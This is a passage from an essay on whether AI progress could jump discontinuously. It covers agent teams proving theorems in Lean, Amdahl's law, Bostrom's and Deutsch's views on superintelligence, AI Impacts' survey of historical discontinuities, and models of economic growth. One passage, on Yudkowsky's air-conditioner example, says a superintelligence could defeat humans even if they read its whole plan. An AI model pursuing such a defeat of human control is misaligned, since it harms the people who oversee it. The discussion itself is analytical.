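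Peng occasionally told the agents what to do first, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents filled in and checked every step of a known proof, a simplified version of Wiles's argument. A mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

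The agents wrote about 6 billion tokens in 11 days. One copy writing continuously at Fable 5.2's speed would have needed about 1.8 years, so finishing in 11 days took the equivalent of about 60 copies. A person typing the same number of words would need over 200 years. By this crude count, faster writing sped up the work by a factor of 115, and running many copies sped it up by another factor of 60. The real advantage over people was much smaller, because mathematicians would not need to write nearly as much. If they needed five years, the agents were about 165 times as fast.

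Running many copies was not enough. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had built. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. An agent can split a hard statement into smaller ones, and other agents can see which pieces are ready to prove. Agents also checked most statements before anyone tried to prove them, which caught several false ones early.

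In November, Anthropic repeated the job with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me and with no researcher directing them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team finished in 28.7 hours and wrote a third as many tokens. The team had a newer model and 47 proved results from the first run, so the time saved does not measure the benefit of more agents.

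One of the agents acted as the lead. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), the lead built a system for assigning tasks and sharing notes within ten minutes. After about half an hour, it postponed 47 difficult statements and assigned almost all the agents to ten easier ones. The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had estimated had less than a 1% chance of being finished. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to the theorem. They divided the work into 2,418 subtasks and finished the proof 18 minutes before the end of the run.

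The average agent wrote about 19 tokens a second, less than a fifth of the speed of the public version of Fable 5.2. If the early version could write as fast as the public one, the agents spent most of their time on other things, such as reading or waiting for Lean and each other.

Companies already use fast writing, exact copying and saved states in real work. They use weight sharing when they train models, but the Fermat agents shared their findings much as people do, through notes and code. Companies use whole data centres to train one model, then mostly run many copies of it on separate groups of chips. Nobody has shown that a large team of agents can merge months of experience into one set of weights while working, though of all these advantages, this one would go furthest beyond what human teams do.

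### Energy

Brains use far less energy than computers. Herculano-Houzel's figure of 6 kilocalories a day for a billion neurons implies about 25 watts for the whole human brain. A high-end AI chip draws around 1,000 watts. If each copy of a model needed its own chip, a gigawatt could run a million copies or 40 million brains. The power needed per copy could be higher or lower, because large models need several chips but can serve many users at once.

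Hinton told a panel at CBMM, a research centre at MIT, that he began to think digital minds might be better than ours while looking for ways to save energy. In his account, digital chips use a lot of power to ensure that the same weights give the same results on any chip, which makes exact copying possible. Analog hardware could use much less by using the quirks of each device, but then the weights would work properly only on the device that learned them. Engineers who matched the brain's low energy use in this way might lose the ability to copy and merge their machines. According to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, his reply to the objection about energy use is that digital computing is simply better if energy is cheap.

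Judging by its price, machine thought seems cheap enough for many jobs. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, or about $36 for an hour of work, comparable to the pay of many skilled workers in the United States. At Fable 5.2's list price, the 6 billion tokens of the first Fermat proof would cost $240,000, plus the cost of what the agents read. Energy limits how many copies can run and how quickly their number can grow, but given these prices, it is not a reason to expect machine thought to stay uncompetitive.

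### What faster thought can't speed up

A cell takes as long to divide however fast anyone thinks about it. Computer scientists have a formula for such limits, called Amdahl's law. If a share s of a job can't go any faster and the rest goes k times as fast, then the whole job goes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast. Suppose experiments take up a tenth of a research project. Thinking a thousand times faster then makes the project 9.9 times as fast, and thinking a million times faster still leaves it just short of 10. The formula applies to teams too. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, 60 agents finish it 8.7 times as fast as one agent, and 1,000 agents only 9.9 times as fast.

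One reply is that s can shrink. Better thinkers can choose more informative experiments, run more of them at the same time, or replace some with calculations. Halving s from 10% to 5% raises the limit from 10 to 20, which extra thinking speed alone could not do. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Mythos 5.2 accurately predicted the structure of 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted. Capsids are the protein shells that deliver gene therapies, and such predictions could save biologists some laboratory work.

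Robots might shorten other steps. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic acknowledging that many of AI's benefits depend on acting in the physical world. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from its predecessor's 27.6%. But robots would not shorten a drug trial that follows patients for five years. This limit matters least in mathematics and software, where computers can do most of the checking, so fast progress in those fields is a poor guide to how fast medicine will advance.

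Coordination among AI agents has improved faster than many people might have expected. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that in 2025 a team of agents did 90.2% better than a single agent in Anthropic's tests, but teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. According to t3n, Anthropic considered teams less suitable at the time for jobs whose steps all depend on each other, as they often do in programming. By November 2026, one engineer had used Fable 5.2 to coordinate over 1,000 agents for eight days, and they produced a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop.

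Proofs are unusually easy to divide, though, because Lean checks every piece and no agent has to trust another's work. A team writing a business plan has no such checker, so it may need to spend much more of its time reviewing and arguing.

### Whether mass copying would cause a jump

Once someone has built one advanced AI, making many more takes little effort. The world might therefore go from no such systems to a huge number almost at once, which looks like a discontinuity in the total amount of intelligence. AI Impacts calls this the "deployment scaling" argument and thinks it rests on a confusion.

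Almost every product, especially software, takes much more work to create than to copy. If easy copying were enough to cause discontinuities, they would be everywhere. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but each already had a slightly worse one, so music playback improves only slightly. AI Impacts concludes that copying may amplify a discontinuity that already exists but probably can't create one.

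This reasoning is sound when an AI replaces a slightly worse AI, as Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1. It is less convincing when an AI replaces people, because people can't be copied. Suppose 1,000 people can do some job and 50 more qualify each year. If a company then runs 100,000 copies of the first AI that can do the job alone, it adds as many capable workers as would otherwise have qualified in 2,000 years.

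AI Impacts could answer that earlier versions of such an AI would already have done part of the job under supervision, and that companies would have copied those versions widely. If the last supervised version had made each person 50 times as productive, the first independent AI would roughly triple the amount of work done instead of multiplying it by 100. The size of the jump therefore depends on how useful the previous version was. Copying also brings the effects sooner, since a company with enough chips can put a new version to work in days, while training 100,000 more people would take years.

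## Whether minds can be different in kind from human ones

A machine that thinks 15 times as fast as a person, or runs as a thousand copies, might still have only thoughts that a person could have had. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could surpass ours. Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group of people. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in a way that extra speed would not explain.

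Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality), only quality superintelligence clearly involves a difference in kind. Bostrom imagines a human mind running 10,000 times as fast and writing a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, but an ordinary student could write the same thesis in a few years. A large company can design an airliner that no employee could design alone, but somebody there understands each part. Bostrom thinks a tightly connected collective could turn into a single mind, so the categories blur. He also expects that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two.

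### Ideas that no amount of time would teach

The case for quality superintelligence starts with a comparison to animals. No chimpanzee has learned why there is no largest prime number, and running its brain a million times faster presumably wouldn't help. Vinge made the same point about dogs. Bostrom adds that people with congenital amusia can't recognise simple tunes, though their minds may otherwise work normally. If a small difference in wiring can prevent one kind of thought, there may be useful kinds of wiring that no human has, and we wouldn't notice that we lacked them.

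It would also be a coincidence if evolution had stopped at exactly the brain that can understand everything. On the podcast AXRP (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he saw no reason to think the human brain was the limit of what physics allows, because mundane limits such as its energy supply and the width of the birth canal had constrained it. But those limits mainly affect the brain's size, and a bigger brain might only give us more of the same kind of thinking.

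Yudkowsky uses an air conditioner to illustrate how an idea can look like magic to someone who understands less. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, he imagines showing the machine's design to someone in 1517. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which makes it colder than the room. Someone who didn't know how pressure affects temperature could study the whole design and still not recognise it as a way to cool a house. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between people and chimpanzees is similar but much larger.

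The example shows that a superintelligence could defeat us even if we had read its whole plan. It doesn't show that its mind would differ in kind from ours, because people in 1517 had the same brains as we do. A good teacher with a bicycle pump could probably have taught them the missing principle in an afternoon, whereas nobody has been able to teach it to a chimpanzee.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

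In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He compares this ability to a number system that can write every whole number, as ours does with ten digits and a rule about their position. Roman numerals, by contrast, need new symbols or ever longer strings of Ms as numbers grow. No other system can write more whole numbers than ours, and Deutsch similarly thinks no other mind could have ideas that people could not understand in principle.

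On this view, our ancestors crossed such a line once, and machines have no second line to cross. A machine could think faster or hold more in mind, but people could use the same hardware to extend their own speed and memory. Deutsch can therefore accept that a small change in the brain had enormous consequences and still deny that a further change would have the same effect. If he is right, superintelligence could change the pace of events or have outsized consequences, but it would not bring a new kind of understanding.

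His argument draws on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing described a simple machine that can imitate any other computing machine, given a description of that machine and enough memory and time. It looks up in the description what the other machine would do next, does it, and repeats. This is why a phone can run games written for a 1980s console. If a brain is a physical system that a computer can simulate, as most people in this debate assume, then brains and computers can all in principle run the same programs. A person with a pencil and enough paper and time could therefore work through every step of a superintelligence's thinking.

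Very simple machines are also universal in this sense. In 1962 Marvin Minsky described one whose rule table has only 28 places. An ape that could reliably follow those rules, with unlimited time and paper, could run any program too. So Turing's result can't explain why people understand algebra and apes don't. Deutsch agrees that hardware is not enough, and says that people have a special kind of program that creates explanations. But no theorem shows that this program can create every possible explanation.

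The comparison with numbers has a similar weakness. Digits that can represent every whole number can't represent a half until someone adds a new symbol, so a system can be complete for one purpose and incomplete for another. Deutsch could answer that people did add the symbol, as he would expect of a universal explainer. That is a fair reply. Nobody can name an idea that people are unable to understand, but that would be true even if there were many such ideas.

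### When "in principle" takes longer than a lifetime

A large language model can produce one token with a trillion multiplications. A person doing them by hand, at one every ten seconds without sleeping, would need about 317,000 years, roughly as long as our species has existed. If all eight billion people shared the work perfectly, a token would take about 21 minutes and a 500-word answer about ten days.

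Humanity could thus carry out the calculation, but nobody would learn anything from doing their share of it. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. Deutsch's argument requires every idea to have an explanation that people can break into manageable pieces and then see as a whole, which is a stronger condition than being able to follow the steps.

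A recent proof shows how hard it is to tell whether such an explanation exists. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he thinks a printed version would be too long for any human to check. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, he joked that a readable version would need about 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at one page an hour, eight hours every day, would take about 86 years.

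But the length of the first explanation found is a poor guide to how short an explanation can be. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that within days, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. If the readable version shrank in proportion, it would be about 1,100 pages, or four to five months of reading.

Some ideas may still have no short explanation. A group could divide up a long one, but then nobody would understand the whole. Being able to understand such an idea "in principle" is little help to anyone who has to act on it. An official with a week to approve a plan that takes 86 years to understand is in much the same position as someone who could never understand it. Deutsch's claim could therefore be true and still give us almost no protection.

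### Chollet's objection

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet gave a different reason to doubt that a mind could be smarter than ours in kind. He argued that intelligence exists only in relation to a body, an environment and a culture, so human intelligence is specialized for human life, just as an octopus's is for the life of an octopus. He doubted that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also pointed out that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence.

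Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats chance on average across all possible problems. For example, if we count every possible sequence of four coin tosses once, three heads are followed by heads as often as by tails, so any method of predicting the fourth toss after three heads is right half the time.

Yudkowsky replied that sequences aren't all equally common in the real world. A thousand heads in a row usually means that something is wrong with the coin. Some methods work in far more real situations than others, which he illustrated with ways of predicting coin tosses. One of them, Laplace's rule, starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads next at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give 151/227, or about 67%. The table compares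 three methods' predictions for different coins after many tosses.

| Predictor | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Repeating pattern HTTHTT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always says 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Laplace's rule | About 73% | About 7% | About 33% |
| A person | About 73% | About 7% | Knows each toss in advance |

Each predictor handles everything the one above it can, and more. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that would belong in another row below the person. People aren't completely general either, but they can work on the Moon, which is very different from the environment that shaped them.

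Yudkowsky answered the point about culture with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. People had built up their knowledge of the board game Go over many generations, and even the most talented person could not reinvent it alone. AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days by playing against itself. But a program can play any number of Go games, and the rules determine who won each one. It can't learn cell biology by playing against itself, so the example shows only that culture is unnecessary in some fields. Language models fit Chollet's picture better, since they learned mostly from human writing. They have also proved theorems that no person had proved, so a mind that learns from a culture isn't limited to what people in that culture already know.

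Chollet also argued that if brains determined success, people with exceptionally high IQs would have extraordinary power, and they don't. Yudkowsky replies that people vary too little for this to be strong evidence. If a new mental ability needed ten separate genes, and half the population had each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. Children would rarely inherit the full set, so natural selection would have little chance to favour the ability. Nearly everyone must therefore have any complex ability that did evolve. Einstein's brain was a slightly different version of the usual design, so we can learn little from his achievements about what a different design could do, just as we can learn little about people from the cleverest chimpanzee.

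This is the best part of the exchange, because it explains why we can't infer the upper limit of intelligence from human geniuses. It removes an argument against minds of a different kind, but doesn't show that such minds are possible.

### Can people follow the proof that VP ≠ VNP?

AI-written mathematics offers a more direct test. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979, usually written VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, which each turn a square table of numbers into one number. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, although the determinant can be computed in far fewer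 steps.

For a table with 13 rows, both formulas have more than six billion terms (NDTV, *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, 2026). A standard shortcut finds the determinant in fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. The proofs rule out any comparable shortcut for the permanent as tables get larger.

According to the notes to Anthropic's 70-page paper, no human mathematician had checked the proof. The proof assistant Lean had checked it, and Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that it passed three independently written checking programs. So people knew the proof was correct before anyone understood it.

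The next day Lance Fortnow, who studies the limits of computation, outlined the method in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. The proof splits the problem into two cases. It settles one by measuring how many rows of a table are independent of each other, and the other by diagonalization, which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Mathematicians have used diagonalization since the nineteenth century, and Fortnow published a survey of it in 2000.

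In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) gave a similar outline, which he introduced as "what little I understand so far". He could see how diagonalization might get around one obstacle that had defeated earlier attempts, but could not yet explain how the proof avoids another. The next day, as more proofs appeared, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that people might need years to understand the new solutions.

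Experts often fail to follow each other's proofs as well, so this situation may not be new. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding several famous results proved by humans. As a student he checked every step of a proof by Johan Håstad, but he couldn't give the intuition behind it when his adviser asked. He only really understood the result years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof.

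The response to OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately, shows how quickly people can come to understand an AI's mathematics. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, wrote that most of the papers released with the proof were hard to read even for experts, but predicted that people would understand them in time. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent almost all her time on the proof for several weeks, with help from colleagues and an OpenAI model. On 4 November, 29 days after the release, she gave a three-hour public lecture on it. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, says that she explained the AI's new idea and where earlier attempts got stuck, but did not get to one major part of the argument. Superinteressante reports that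 a mathematician has since summarised the argument of another October proof, which was 49 pages long, in half a page.

The AI proofs so far are like the air conditioner in that experts did not foresee the ideas but can learn them. This is moderate evidence for Deutsch's view, since the ideas come from a machine that now outperforms people on many of these problems. It is not strong evidence, because every proof in Lean consists of small steps that a person could check. People also chose the questions, and an idea we could never understand might not answer any question we know how to ask.

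Checking a proof is also different from learning from it. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and compared the method to strip mining. If they have still learned almost nothing after several years of effort, with AI models helping to explain the proof, that would be much stronger evidence against Deutsch than the confusion of the first few weeks.

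Fortnow and Aaronson disagree about how soon P versus NP, the best-known open problem in their field, will be solved. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Aaronson now feels that a proof that the answer is no can't be far away, while Fortnow doesn't expect one in his lifetime from people or machines. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow compares using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. But people with much the same brains as those cavemen did reach the moon, after thousands of years of smaller discoveries. A reader of the post replied that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematics in months. If so, AI could find the proof through speed alone, and people might spend decades catching up with it.

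## Breaks in the history of technology and economic growth

People who expect AI to advance without a break often argue that technology nearly always advances that way. AI Impacts, the research group that found most arguments for a jump in AI unconvincing, spent several years checking this claim against the historical record.

### Thirty-eight trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, began with a search for inventions that might have caused a jump. For each one, the researchers chose measures with enough historical data, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. They calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented, and judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the record to stand out from it.

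Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Many of those trends were too patchy to extrapolate. Ten events each caused a clear jump worth more than a century of earlier progress.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
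| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
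| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub>, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

AI Impacts estimates, from records of real crossings, that the first transatlantic telegraph cable increased message speed by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Before the cable, even urgent messages between London and New York had to cross by sea, which took over a week. The cable carried a 98-word message from Queen Victoria in about 16 hours. At that rate, a 140-character message, the length used in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, takes around four hours. A ship that crosses in ten days averages about 12 knots, so a four-hour crossing would require 720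 knots. If ships gained a third of a knot every year, they would need more than 2,000 years to reach that speed.

The jump disappears for longer messages. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), the cable also failed after 400 messages because an engineer raised the voltage and destroyed the insulation, and lasting service began only in July 1866. AI Impacts found no jump between 1840 and 2015 when it measured telecommunications by how much information a link could carry and how far. The same invention can therefore be a break of two thousand years or an ordinary step, depending on what one measures.

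The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual progress can cause a jump. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 was already about as fast as the best ocean liners, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes then got faster and flew further, but this didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. By then planes were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Someone who had tracked the range of planes could have seen the jump coming. An AI that does most of a job well but can't finish it alone could be in the same position as the early planes.

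Jumps were most common in features that matter but are not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. In the later version of the study, AI Impacts (2015) counts an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in the 16 trends of this kind, and 0.7 in the other 22. Six trends measured something close to a product's main purpose, and none of them had a jump equal to a century of progress. This fits Christiano's rule that progress is smooth on whatever people are trying hardest to improve, though six trends is a small sample.

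Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, then began rising by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace suggests that people should expect more fast progress after a jump, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

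### What the selection does to the odds

AI Impacts found a clear jump, equal to over a century of progress at the earlier rate, in 32% of the trends it studied. Because it went looking for jumps, it treats this figure as a loose upper bound on the rate for technology in general. The share would probably be lower among randomly chosen trends.

The study could also be biased toward finding too few jumps, because AI Impacts examined some trends for only part of their history. Many of the jumps it found were where nobody had expected any, and Grace came to think that jumps were more common than the group had first believed, though still not very common.

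On average, each trend had a clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at its earlier rate about once every thousand years. At that frequency, someone tracking 100 separate measures of AI would see about one such jump every decade, and someone tracking a single broad measure would probably never see one. Forecasters can therefore reasonably expect a jump somewhere in AI while giving low odds to a jump in general ability. The study found no jump of even ten years' progress in its two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs and the error rate in recognising images, but two trends are too few to show that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies.

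The study is better evidence of how often jumps happen than of whether AI will have one. It gives low starting odds of a jump in AI, which good evidence about AI itself could easily outweigh.

### Nuclear weapons and the cost of a jump

Nuclear weapons are the largest jump in the table. In a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

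Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear fission to illustrate a threshold in intelligence, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump in explosive power mainly to nuclear reactions releasing vastly more energy than chemical ones. Even a poor nuclear bomb would therefore beat the best chemical explosive. The chain reaction still mattered, according to Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material to explode at all, which made it hard to start with a weak version. A reader objected that engineers later built very weak nuclear bombs. Those would have been possible in principle in 1945, but perhaps no easier to make than stronger ones.

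The jump in power did not clearly make explosions any cheaper. AI Impacts compares the cost of the same explosive energy, in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT or its equivalent |
| --- | --- |
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bomb, without development costs | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bomb, with development costs | $111,000 |

These estimates are rough. The figures for chemical explosives cover only the explosive itself. Grace (2015) points out in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that one plane can deliver a nuclear bomb, while an equivalent load of ordinary bombs needs many planes and crews. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen much more abruptly than the cost of an explosion.

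Value for money should arguably improve smoothly even when technical performance doesn't. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. If today's guns fire bullets at 100, manufacturers will pay almost a hundred times as much to reach 500. When they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but buyers pay so much more that they get little more for each dollar. Grace describes a similar process over time, in which every project gets a little cheaper each year. If a project were a great bargain this year, someone would have done it last year, when it was already a good one.

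Nuclear weapons fit this argument less well than their cost suggests, as Grace acknowledges. Most physicists came to think them possible only around 1939, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall. The United States began building them almost as soon as it took the idea seriously, and it paid extra for speed because it was at war. Investors can't spend money early on a gain they don't foresee, so nothing smooths it out. The huge sums companies already spend on AI should therefore smooth out the gains they foresee, such as those from more computing power, but not the gains from an idea that nobody has had.

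The argument also concerns value for money, which is not always what matters. The atomic bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 were more powerful than any before them, and that mattered even though the equivalent amount of TNT would have cost about the same. An AI that was ten times as capable as its rivals and ten times as expensive would be no better value, but its owner could still use it to do things that nobody else could.

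### Hanson's growth modes

The largest changes in economic history came from new ways of life, such as farming, rather than from any single invention. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the past two million years into a few long periods, or modes, in each of which the world economy doubled at a steady pace. It also includes the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

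| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million years ago |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In each new growth mode, the economy grew about 140 to 250 times as fast as in the one before. If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, the economy will double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought this shift could happen within a century, and that the economy might then grow more in six years than it had since two million BC. He admitted that this sounds fantastic, but a forecast of industrial growth would also have sounded fantastic to a farmer before the Industrial Revolution.

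A new mode of growth can start small inside the old economy and grow faster than it until it takes over. The change is sharp if the new mode replaces the old one, as farms replaced hunting grounds, and gradual if the two help each other, as industry helped farmers. Hanson suggests that a mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or has some key technology. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) called the evidence for another mode weak, and in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he described the data on the earliest periods as "pretty poor".

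Hanson's model put 2020 halfway through the transition from farming to industry, when the growth rate should have been the average of the farming and industrial rates, or between 5% and 6% a year. World output actually grows a little under 3% a year. Hanson found that his method estimated growth rates better than dates, so the transition may just be late. But a forecast from three or four past growth modes can't be precise, and the most recent mode already fits poorly.

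### Kremer and one accelerating curve

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains why growth sped up without dividing history into separate growth modes. A larger population has more inventors, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. For most of history, better technology let the land feed more people, who then invented more. If each person is equally likely to invent something, the population's growth rate should rise in proportion to its size.

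Kremer tested this on estimates of world population since one million BC. Annual population growth rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people. If that pattern held, a population of one billion would double in about 100 years, then in 50, then in 25. Because each doubling would take half as long as the last, the population would reach infinity within 200 years.

He also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off several regions from each other. The larger regions could hold more people, so his theory predicts that they would develop faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This order matches the prediction, but five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. The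 Tasmanian case is disputed here, as it is in Henrich's work.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two other electrical engineers noticed the same pattern. They extended the curve and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their forecast was more accurate than most demographers' for a while, but IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that population began to fall behind their curve around 1993. The date has now passed, and UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) notes that the world's fertility rate is slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Kremer's explanation is that people have fewer children once they are rich enough, so better technology no longer produces more inventors. AI could restore the link if companies used their extra wealth to build more machines that can invent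 things.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a curve of this type to world output instead of population and allowed for random shocks such as epidemics. When he plots output on a suitable scale, the farming and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from a nearly straight line. His model projects that output will become infinite around 2047. Roodman doesn't believe this, because it would break the laws of physics. He takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could either grow enormously or collapse.

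### Can the record tell a step from a curve?

The same history can support either account. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double after the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. That looks like one accelerating curve, but the next doubling, which ended in 1995, took 20 years, and growth has not sped up since. On the steps account, these doubling times reflect a change from farming to industry that is now complete or nearly so.

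Garfinkel (2020) argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the older figures are too unreliable to support the curve. As far as he can tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in an earlier book. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and a single transition fits the data at least as well.

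An error of 50% in a single population estimate is enough to make slowing growth look like acceleration. Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, annual growth rose from about 0.04% before the year 1 to 0.06% after it. If the population in the year 1 was really 255 million, growth fell from about 0.04% to 0.03%.

In a long reply to Garfinkel, Christiano accepted that the figures for the first 1,500 years are mostly noise, but he thought that removing them hurt both accounts about equally. The data since 1500 are good, and he argued that a model with several modes fits them very badly, even though it has more numbers to adjust and so should fit better. Roodman was less sure. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he said that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, since even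 his own model did not easily account for how high output was in 1820. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on trend in a crude graph, but the group has no settled view.

Roodman also pointed out that the choice between Hanson's modes and the curve matters less than it seems. If each mode is over a hundred times as fast as the last, the modes soon follow each other within days, and growth explodes much as it does on the curve. But a single transition that is already over would give no reason to expect another. All three accounts are still possible. Long-run history shows that growth can speed up enormously, which is evidence against treating 3% a year as a law of nature, but we can't infer from it whether AI will make growth speed up again.

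### Kurzweil's accelerating trend

Two of the best-known arguments for continuity lead to nearly opposite forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects superintelligence soon because he expects existing trends to continue. He argues in his "law of accelerating returns" that each generation of technology helps people build the next one faster. Each technology eventually reaches its limits, but another takes over. The amount of computing a dollar buys grew exponentially as computers moved from mechanical switches to vacuum tubes, transistors and microchips, although each worked differently.

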